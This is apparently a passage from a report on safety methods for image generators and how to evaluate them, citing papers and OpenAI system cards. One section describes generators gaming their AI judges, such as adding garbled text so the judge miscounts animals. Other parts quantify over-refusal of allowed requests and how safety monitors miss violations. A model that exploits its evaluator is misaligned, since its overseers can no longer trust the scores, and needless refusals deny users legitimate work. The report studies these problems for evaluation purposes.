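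The table shows the main results. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are collections of prompts that people wrote, and neither was in the training data. FID measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well pictures match ordinary prompts, so higher is better.

| Generator | Unsafe share, own test set | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
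| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| With AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| With AlignGuard | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 75.2 | 34.7 |

Training reduced image quality slightly for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and more for SDXL. It also worked on 200 concepts that were not in the training data, lowering the unsafe share for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.41 to 0.06. Against four methods for disguising harmful prompts, the trained model's unsafe share was 0.07 to 0.12, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for the original model.

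Liu and colleagues conclude that more data gives better results, but the unsafe share didn't fall steadily as they added data. It was 0.10 with a tenth of the data, 0.16 with a quarter, 0.17 with half, and 0.07 with all of it. The test used 8,000 prompts, too many for chance in the test to explain such differences. Training may vary from run to run, and a developer can't tell from these four numbers how much data a new category would need.

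### Harm defined in the prompt

AlignGuard always labeled the picture from the rewritten prompt as preferred, whatever it showed, and used no judge to compare the pictures. The harm was therefore defined in text, by a list of concepts and by how a language model rewrote prompts to remove them.

Some of the rejected pictures were probably harmless. Before training, the classifiers flagged Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures as unsafe for only 51 percent of the test prompts. If the training prompts were similar, the classifiers would have flagged only about half of the rejected pictures. The preferred pictures also differed from the rejected ones in more than safety. The rewriting instructions specified "a very positive statement", even one opposed to the original, so the training may have taught the generator to draw cheerful scenes as well as safe ones.

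A list of concepts also leaves implicit some decisions that a written policy would have to state. AlignGuard's harmful prompts include angry workers fighting the police and a zombie wandering the streets. A news site might need the first picture, and a maker of horror games might need the second. AlignGuard contains no sentence forbidding these pictures, so neither could edit one to allow the picture it needs.

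The method also misses harm that appears only in the picture. The kitchen shop's prompt about a toddler helping with the housework contains nothing to rewrite, so the method would never produce a pair in which the rejected picture shows the child drinking drain cleaner.

The measurements have weaknesses too. The unsafe share comes from two older classifiers, NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which caught only 53 percent of the violations in the TwoHamsters test. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the same pair flagged 50 percent of one set of Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures as unsafe, while a vision-language model flagged 79 percent. The gap suggests how much such classifiers can miss, but the vision-language model may be too strict, since it also flagged 12.5 percent of pictures made from ordinary captions.

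Lei and colleagues also tested AlignGuard, under its earlier name SafetyDPO. On AlignGuard's own dataset, the unsafe share for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.43 to 0.36, a reduction of 16 percent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a reduction of 86 percent with the same two classifiers. The original model's scores also differ between the two papers, so the tests must have differed in other ways, and Lei and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Until someone explains the gap, AlignGuard's results support the claim that paired pictures work better than black ones more strongly than they support any estimate of how much harm the training removes.

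### Different limits for different users

Lei and colleagues designed their method, PSA, for people who disagree about what is acceptable. A medical teacher may want anatomically accurate images that a parent would block. They simulated 1,000 users with different ages, religions and health conditions, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which of seven categories each user would ban. Three further categories, including illegal content, were meant to be banned for everyone.

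As in AlignGuard, one picture comes from an unsafe prompt and the other from its safe rewrite, but here the user's preferences determine which is labeled as preferred. For a violent prompt, that is the safe picture if the user bans violence and the violent one if the user allows it. A small adapter feeds the user's profile into the generator at every denoising step.

The profile is essential because the same two pictures can have opposite labels for different users. Without it, a pair from a user who bans battle wounds and a pair from a user who allows them would largely cancel out. Consent is a similar problem. No number of pairs can teach a generator whether the sleeping friend agreed to the joke, so the request would have to include that information, as a PSA request includes the profile.

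With SDXL, the share of unsafe images on the researchers' own test set fell from 0.58 to 0.10 for the most restrictive of five sample profiles and to 0.39 for the most permissive. The adapter may therefore remove some content that a permissive user would accept. Beauty scores rose slightly with the permissive profile and fell with the restrictive one.

Lei and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each picture respected the user's limits. PSA's pictures passed 68 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the best alternative, which combined AlignGuard with a language model that rewrote the prompt for each user. GPT-4.1-mini had also inferred the limits, which probably makes the result look better than it is, although Lei and colleagues report that its judgments agreed well with those of human experts.

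A comparison of the inputs is more informative for written policies. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of images that the vision-language model judged unsafe fell from 79 to 51 percent when the adapter received only personal details such as age and religion. It fell to 29 percent when the adapter received only the lists of banned and allowed categories, and to 27 percent with both. The lists alone therefore produced nearly all of the reduction. A service can ask users for such lists instead of guessing from their religion what might offend them, and Lei and colleagues recommend explicit settings over guesses. They also warn that the method may miss symbols and metaphors, because it learns from concepts stated in words.

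### Training on a judge's score

The judge can also score individual pictures instead of comparing pairs, and reinforcement learning can train the generator to produce pictures that score higher. In a simplified example, the generator draws four pictures for "three green apples to the left of a blue bowl". The judge checks the number of apples, their color, the bowl's color and the position. One picture meets all four criteria, two meet three, and one meets two, so the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Training makes the first picture more likely and the last one less likely, and has little effect on the other two because their scores equal the average.

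*WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat team, uses checklists of this kind on a large scale. A model turns each prompt into visible criteria before the generator draws anything, so the judge applies the same criteria to every picture for that prompt. The judge gives a decision and its evidence for each criterion. Three further judges score beauty, the correctness of any lettering, and whether the picture looks natural. The developers found general vision-language models poor at recognizing malformed bodies and objects, so they trained a separate detector to find these defects.

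*WeLM-Image* combines its scores for edited pictures in a way that would suit a safety rule:

$$r = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q)$$

Here $r_P$ measures whether the generator made the requested change, $r_C$ whether it left everything else alone, and $r_Q$ the visual quality. An edit that changes nothing would score very well on $r_C$ and $r_Q$, but its $r_P$ is 0, so the whole reward is 0. If a safety verdict replaced $r_P$, an image with a violation would get a reward of 0 regardless of its visual quality.

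*Lens* (2026) uses a simpler judge. GPT-4.1-mini receives the prompt, the picture and one written criterion, and returns 1 if the picture fully satisfies the criterion or 0 if it clearly fails. The criteria concern visual quality, but a developer could use the same format for a criterion such as "no child is drinking from a container of cleaning product".

Reinforcement learning uses only the score, so the generator has to find out by trial and error what would improve it. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) gets more information from the judge by backpropagation, the calculation that neural networks use in training to work out how each weight affected the result. The judge receives a picture $x$ and a question $q$ with a desired answer $a$, usually "yes" or "no", and the loss is

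$$L = -\log P_{\text{judge}}(a \mid x, q)$$

The program traces this loss back through the judge to the pixels, then to an adapter in the generator. The judge's weights stay fixed. The generator therefore learns which changes to the picture would make the desired answer more likely, not only that the answer was wrong. Unfinished pictures are too noisy to judge, so the method estimates the finished picture and uses that estimate as the judge's input.

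The test used prompts that require common sense, such as knowing that a pen standing in a glass of water should look bent. With plain prompts, training raised the accuracy of Flux Schnell, a fast image generator, from 24 to 45 percent. With prompts that a language model had expanded with more detail, training raised it from 51 to 62 percent. Some of the expanded prompts stated the right answer outright, but the generator drew it only after training.

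Training takes at most three minutes on one A100 chip, but each run covers only one prompt and one question. The developer also needs access to the judge's weights, which rules out commercial models available only through an online service. Reinforcement learning works with any judge that returns a score.

### How a generator exploits its judge

Training on a judge's scores can make the judge's mistakes more common. Black and colleagues found an example when they rewarded Stable Diffusion for drawing the right number of animals. Their judge, LLaVA, was easily influenced by writing in a picture, so the generator learned to add garbled text that resembled the right number. For example, it wrote something close to "six" above a picture of eight turtles.

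*Dual-Process Image Generation* shows two milder cases. When the researchers used a red line to show how thick a cartoon's outlines should be, the generator also turned the outlines red. When they asked for a marked point to be closer to the viewer, the generator raised the ground. Backpropagation may be especially prone to this, since a similar calculation can produce pictures designed to fool a model. The researchers suggest using it deliberately to find pictures on which the judge and people disagree.

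These illustrations don't show how often such exploitation happens, but researchers have measured a related problem, in which the number a developer watches improves while the pictures get worse. Fu and colleagues found that with longer training, plain Diffusion-DPO first raised two automatic quality scores and then let them level off or fall. Liu and colleagues applied UCE, a concept erasure method, to all 723 of their concepts. The unsafe share fell to 0.02, lower than AlignGuard's, but CLIPScore on ordinary prompts dropped from 33.5 to 3.1, meaning the pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompts. UCE wasn't trained on the classifiers' verdicts, but a generator rewarded only for safe verdicts could also end up making pictures unrelated to their prompts.

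An invented example shows why a judge's test results may not hold after training. Suppose a generator produces 100 violations in every 1,000 pictures, and the judge catches 90 bloody injuries but misses 10 bloodless ones. Training reduces the bloody injuries to 5, but the bloodless ones increase to 15 because the judge doesn't penalize them. By the judge's count, violations have fallen by 94 percent. The true fall is 80 percent, and the judge's recall has dropped from 90 to 25 percent although the judge hasn't changed.

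False alarms also cause lasting damage. A guardrail that wrongly blocks a museum's picture of a revolver can be corrected in an afternoon, but a generator that has learned from the same judge to avoid drawing revolvers has to be retrained.

Developers can limit these effects by keeping the generator close to the original model and combining several judges with different weaknesses. They should also evaluate the result with a judge not used in training and have people examine a sample.

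### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have put all the pieces together by having a judge apply written safety principles to pictures and training an image generator on its verdicts. One may exist in so large and fast-moving a field. The work described above comes close from several directions:

| Method | Where the training signal comes from | Written criteria? | Aimed at safety? |
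|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard | Which prompt produced the picture | No, a list of concepts | Yes |
| PSA | The prompt and the user's banned categories | Partly | Yes |
| *Lens* | A model that checks the picture | Yes | No |
| *WeLM-Image* | Several models that check the picture | Yes | No |
| *Dual-Process Image Generation* | A model that answers a question about the picture | Yes | No |

*AGFSync* (2024) already used AI feedback to build preference pairs for ordinary pictures, such as a field of sunflowers and a slice of key lime pie. Training on safety verdicts would therefore probably work to some degree. How well it would work for compositional harm is unknown, and there are two practical reasons for caution.

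Accidental harm is rare. Suppose one in 200 pictures of a toddler helping with the housework shows the child drinking drain cleaner. If the generator draws 16 pictures for each round of training, only about 8 percent of rounds will contain a violation, and it will learn nothing about the rule from the others. *WeLM-Image* avoids wasted rounds by keeping only prompts whose pictures receive clearly different scores. A safety team could do the same, but would first have to find prompts that produce the harm often enough.

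Rarity also makes false alarms more damaging. Among 1,000 such pictures, 5 would be violations. A judge that caught all 5 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag about 15 in total, two thirds of them harmless. The generator might then learn to avoid toddlers with cups. With this many pictures, a person can prevent that by checking the 15 flagged ones before they enter the training set, which takes a few minutes.

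A convincing experiment would generate both images in each pair from the same prompt, so that any difference in harm came from the images alone. It would compare training on pairs labelled by a judge with training on pairs made with AlignGuard's rewritten prompts, and test the trained generator on combinations that were not in the training data. People who had not seen the judge's verdicts would decide whether the images had become safer. Repeating the training with one sentence of the policy changed would show whether the wording affected the results or whether the judge was mostly reflecting the notion of harm it had already learned, as Bai and colleagues suspected of their feedback model for text.

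### Rewriting prompts instead of training

A service that runs its own generator can avoid training altogether. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, describes VALOR, a system that rewrites risky prompts and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. VALOR checks each prompt for banned words, phrases close in meaning to known unsafe ones, and bad combinations of a place and an act, such as pole dancing in Congress. It also analyzes the prompt's grammar, because a generator given "naked running is forbidden" may draw naked runners.

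A language model rewrites any prompt that fails these checks, following written instructions on what to remove. If a classifier still flags the image as unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" to the prompt and generates the image again.

On a set of sexual prompts, VALOR raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's share of safe pictures from 68 to 93 percent. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later version that Zhao and colleagues use as an example of cleaner training data, reached 91 percent without VALOR. On prompts that break social norms, VALOR raised the share from 91.5 to 96.8 percent, and rewriting every prompt without any checks gave 97.3 percent. The checks therefore added no safety in this test, but with them the full system changed only 6.5 percent of harmless prompts.

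VALOR adds about 0.5 to 2.5 seconds per picture. A developer can change its instructions the same day, whereas a new AlignGuard expert needs new pairs and hours of training. VALOR's instructions deserve the same scrutiny as any other policy. They ban the word "zombie", and they also ban irreverent behavior in "nationally sensitive locations", which would rule out a good deal of political satire.

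Prompt rewriting stops working as soon as someone runs the generator without it. Liu and colleagues recommend merging AlignGuard's adapter into the generator's weights and releasing only the merged model, so that nobody can remove the adapter by deleting a file. Someone with enough pictures and computing power could still retrain the model to produce harmful content.

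## Checking the deployed system

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can act on every request. It can refuse the prompt, reject an uploaded photograph, train the generator to draw something milder, or block the finished picture. OpenAI does all four and publishes test results in its system cards, which are reports on a model's safeguards.

### From request to picture

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a classmate and types "put a bottle in her hand and make her look drunk". In ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a language model first compares the request with the policy and can refuse it. A monitoring model then examines the words and the photograph. If it finds no violation, the generator makes the edit, and the monitor examines the result before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the monitor is a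 multimodal model trained to reason about the user's intent and content policies. It is therefore a judge with a written policy and can fail in the same ways as other judges.

A user might upload a harmless photograph of a classmate with a prompt that would also be harmless if it described a comic character. OpenAI analyzes uploads and prompts together to look for malicious edits that combine the two, but the system cannot determine whether the classmate agreed.

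OpenAI also checks uploads with narrower tools. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes software from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, that compares uploads with known images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and bans the account. A separate classifier detects uploads that show realistic children, because at launch OpenAI did not let users edit photographs of children.

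OpenAI tuned this classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognized 97 percent of the 1,113 photorealistic images of children. But a fifth of the images it labeled as children, or about 270, showed something else. The service could therefore refuse to edit a young-looking adult's own holiday photograph.

Text inside a picture can also be dangerous. Before releasing Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI asked it for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert found that a few were accurate enough to help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that the company then wrote an image-specific version of its biological policy, which the monitor applies to every input and output. OpenAI can also suspend accounts that show a pattern of such misuse.

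Video is harder to check than a still image because a frame can look harmless until viewers see what comes before or after it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that the video company Runway built for live generation. The system checks the user's input, scans frames while the video is playing, and stops the stream if it finds a violation. It then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it. The system card for OpenAI's *Sora 2* lists checks on frames, audio transcripts, and written descriptions of the finished scene.

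### Two checks on the same 685 pictures

The Images 2.0 card gives separate results for the check on the request and the check on the image. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce violations in every category it tracks and generated 3,112 pictures from them. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was that 685 broke the policy. For each of these, OpenAI recorded whether the request check would have stopped the prompt and whether the image check would have stopped the picture.

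The table includes the results for thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request before drawing. The four rows that divide up the violating pictures are calculated from OpenAI's published totals.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the request check | 60 | 49 |
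| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Recall of the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In instant mode, a service that checked only the request would have shown 156 of the violating pictures. Adding the image check stopped 129 of those and left 27.

The image check worked almost as well when the request had looked acceptable. It caught 83 percent of the pictures whose requests had passed the request check and 89 percent of those whose requests had failed it. In thinking mode, the figures were 76 and 78 percent. The two checks therefore have mostly different weaknesses, which is why combining them helps so much.

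The 129 pictures may not all have shown harm that was missing from the request. OpenAI designed every prompt to produce a violation, so some of them disguised a request for harmful content. Others may have been vague, and the generator may have added the harmful detail. The published figures don't separate disguised requests from vague ones. They are also of little use for understanding accidents like the toddler with the drain cleaner, because a parent asking for a picture of housework isn't trying to get around a policy.

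OpenAI also reports that 99.1 percent of the outputs were safe, counting as safe any violating pictures that the checks would have blocked. The recall figures are a better measure of the checks, because 78 percent of the pictures were acceptable before any blocking and a service that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

### Why thinking mode drew fewer violations

In thinking mode, 6.7 percent of the pictures broke the policy, compared with 22 percent in instant mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to training in "safe completions", which teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. For example, if a user asks for a realistic photograph of a mayor taking a bribe, the model might draw a cartoon of an unnamed official.

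The request check had a recall of only 47.8 percent in thinking mode, but this does not mean that the check had become worse. The training had changed which violations were left for it to find:

| Violating pictures per 1,000 generated | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request check would have caught them | 170 | 32 | 81% |
| Request check would have missed them | 50 | 35 | 30% |

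The training seems to have worked best on harm that was evident from the request. The remaining violations were also harder for the image check to detect. As a result, the two modes had almost the same share of undetected violations, 0.87 percent of all pictures in instant mode and 0.84 percent in thinking mode.

The thinking-mode figures are somewhat less certain. OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly to collect enough violations, so a few prompts that reliably defeat the training may account for many of the 464 violations.

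Safe completions can also fail users in ways that a count of refusals would miss. For example, a political cartoonist might ask for a picture that the policy allows and get a bland one.

### What changed with Images 2.5

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two versions of the generator, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst showed the user an unsafe picture for 1.09 percent of prompts and Flare for 1.41 percent, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. These differences were not statistically significant under McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture rose significantly, from 75.2 percent for Images 2.0 to 77.0 percent for Sunburst and 79.4 percent for Flare.

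The 1.64 percent rate for Images 2.0 is almost twice the rate in OpenAI's April test of the same product. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed between the tests. Rates from different cards therefore do not form a trend, even when the same company published them.

The results for Sunburst differ greatly between categories. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that every block prevented an unsafe picture.

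| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of violations that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 5% |

The service relies almost entirely on blocking to handle sexual prompts, and the blocking works well. For wrongdoing, about one violation in five got through. This may be because nudity is visible, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram. But the percentages fit a set of only 245 prompts, which would make the 2.86 percent seven pictures.

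OpenAI does not give compromising pictures of real people a separate row but puts them under "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards, and requests based on images. The rate for this group fell from 2.08 percent to 1.64 percent for Sunburst and 1.53 percent for Flare, again without a significant difference. Protection for real people could have worsened while something else in the group improved. OpenAI lists religious satire among the things to guard against, so blocking it also improves the score.

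OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the model that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, meaning the marks that show where a picture came from. Anyone comparing the card's rates with those for Images 2.5 should first check whether OpenAI used the same prompts and grader.

### The price in refused requests

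The 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generation is more helpful on over-refusal, because it measures both how often the system allows harmful images and how often it refuses acceptable requests. OpenAI first tested the system with only its automatic blocks on prompts and images, then tested it again with the chat model also able to refuse requests.

| Test prompts | Safeguards | Outputs without a violation | Allowed requests accepted |
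|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | Blocks only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| From human testers | Blocks and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Machine-written | Blocks only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Machine-written | Blocks and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocks only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-world scenarios | Blocks and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals cut the rate of violations from 45 to 29 per 1,000 but raised the rate of wrongly refused requests from 59 to 144 per 1,000. If the service received equal numbers of harmful and allowed requests of this kind, it would wrongly refuse about five more requests for every violation it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. Most people would accept this to prevent sexual pictures of children, but not to prevent mildly gory Halloween posters.

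Chat refusals added far fewer wrongful refusals on the prompts that OpenAI wrote to reflect real use. They prevented about 3 more violations per 1,000 and wrongly refused about 3 more allowed requests. Ordinary requests rarely come near the limits of a policy, so an overcautious model has fewer chances to refuse them. If people made 4 billion allowed requests a week, wrongly refusing 7 in 1,000 would still mean 28 million mistakes.

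Surprisingly, the real-world prompts led to more violations than the adversarial ones, at about 7 percent compared with 3 to 5 percent. The harmful real-world requests may have been worded so plainly that neither the chat model nor the blocks detected them. If so, a developer that tests only with obvious attacks will miss much of the problem.

OpenAI was trying to reduce refusals when the feature launched. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written that week, Joanne Jang described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. The policy allowed violence in fiction and hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. A cautious judge will often refuse when it is unclear whether such an exception applies.

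A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, gives a more recent example. A user of gpt-image-2, the developer version of Images 2.0, asked for a surreal picture of two women in leotards and goth makeup hosting an aerobics show. The service blocked the request even though the user had chosen the lower moderation setting. The user reported that ChatGPT always allowed such requests. According to the error message, the check responsible was at the output stage, in the category "sexual". One complaint is not enough to show how common such blocks are.

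The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how often the system accepts allowed requests. They show that few violations got through, but not how many harmless pictures the checks also blocked.

### What the tests leave out

All the detection rates for Images 2.0 are based on the 685 and 464 pictures that the grading model classified as violations. Asking the model for ten judgments reduces random mistakes but does little about consistent ones, because a model that cannot recognize a broken arm without blood is likely to miss it all ten times.

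Suppose another 100 of the 3,112 pictures were violations that neither the grader nor the checks could detect. The combined recall would then be 658 out of 785, or 84 percent instead of 96 percent, and undetected violations would make up 4.1 percent of the pictures instead of 0.9 percent. OpenAI's table would be the same. The grader and the monitor might well miss the same violations if the company built them from similar models.

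Harm that depends on outside facts, such as the sleeping friend's objection to the birthday card, is missing for the same reason. Thinking mode can also make several pictures from one prompt, but the results count each picture separately. A series that is harmful only as a whole could therefore pass every check and be counted as safe.

OpenAI emphasizes that its adversarial prompts do not show how often violations happen in ordinary use. To estimate the number of unsafe pictures from Sunburst's 1.09 percent rate, a reader would need to know how many such requests people make. If the service handled 4 billion requests a week and one in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, it would produce about 44,000 unsafe pictures a week. If one in 100,000 did, it would produce about 440. OpenAI could estimate the actual share by having people examine a random sample of real requests, with suitable protection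 for users' privacy.

### Evidence from other developers

Other companies have published different kinds of evidence. Google's 2024 technical report on its generator Imagen 3 describes training data filtering, automated safety tests, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Midjourney's community guidelines ban gore and adult content but don't show how reliably the company enforces these rules. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 is mostly about text.

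In its 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an image-editing model with downloadable weights, Black Forest Labs reported that outside testers had tried to make the model produce child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. The testers used text prompts both alone and with uploaded pictures.

Unlike the Images 2.0 card, none of these four documents gives separate detection rates for a request check and an image check. Companies update such documents often, so a reviewer should look for the latest versions before ranking the developers.

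Published figures matter most for child sexual abuse material, because outsiders generally cannot lawfully collect images to run their own tests. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a classifier that detects this material. The card covers tests on stored images and in live use, performance across demographic groups, trials with partners, and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the release as a rare move. Platforms had been relying on very few classifiers, all opaque, to find previously unidentified abuse images. An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, had called for cards that report results separately for photographs and AI-generated images.

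### When anyone can download the generator

With open weights, whoever runs the generator decides whether to use the checks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with a separate filter for sexual images, which users could turn off with a small change to the code. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* states that the filter can identify such images, but many of its fields contain only the words "More information needed". Black Forest Labs' license for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] requires filters or manual review, which binds a law-abiding business but does not physically stop anyone from running the model without them.

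Open weights also change which test result matters. If OpenAI had released Images 2.0 for download, the relevant figure would be the 22 percent of pictures that broke the policy before any check, not the 0.9 percent that got past the checks in instant mode. People could raise that 22 percent by retraining the model. A company can correct its own servers within hours, but it cannot update copies that other people have saved.

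However, this access helps outside researchers, who can run the generator as often as they like, test it without its filters, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same version. A hospital or school can also apply its own policy to the model. One free tool for this is the moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which accepts text and images and returns a score for each category of harm. Other checks would be needed alongside it, since OpenAI's moderation service missed most of the unsafe image sets in the test by Lv and colleagues.

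### A checklist for an outside reviewer

1. Get the policy and record the version. Note the date, the model, the moderation setting and whether thinking mode is on. Put satire, medical pictures and other disputed cases in separate groups, so that blocking them doesn't automatically count as a success.

2. Ask for results on the same pictures with no checks, with each check alone, and with all of them. The developer should report how many violations each check caught that the others missed. For open weights, test the generator without filters and again after a small amount of retraining.

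3. Use adversarial prompts, ordinary prompts and allowed prompts that come close to a violation, and report them separately. Repeat the ordinary ones many times. If one picture in 200 goes wrong, 600 pictures give about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

4. Test uploads together with prompts. Use photographs of adult volunteers who have agreed to the test, and include edits where the photograph and the words are harmless separately. Leave child sexual abuse material to organizations with legal authority to handle it.

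5. Have people label a random sample without seeing the model's verdict, including pictures that every check passed. If they find no violations among 300 such pictures, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. For consent and other outside facts, give them the information that the picture lacks.

6. Count wrongly refused requests, and record the stage and category of each block. Also count pictures that the system delivered but made much tamer than an allowed request called for.

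7. Give the number of cases behind every percentage. Report likeness separately from other harms, and compare error rates across demographic groups.

8. Follow pictures after they leave the service. OpenAI attaches provenance data to the file and, since Images 2.5, adds Google's invisible SynthID watermark to the picture. Check whether the marks survive cropping, compression and a screenshot, and how long the company takes to act when the person in a picture reports it.

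9. Keep the test prompts private and run them again whenever the developer changes the model, the policy or the monitor.
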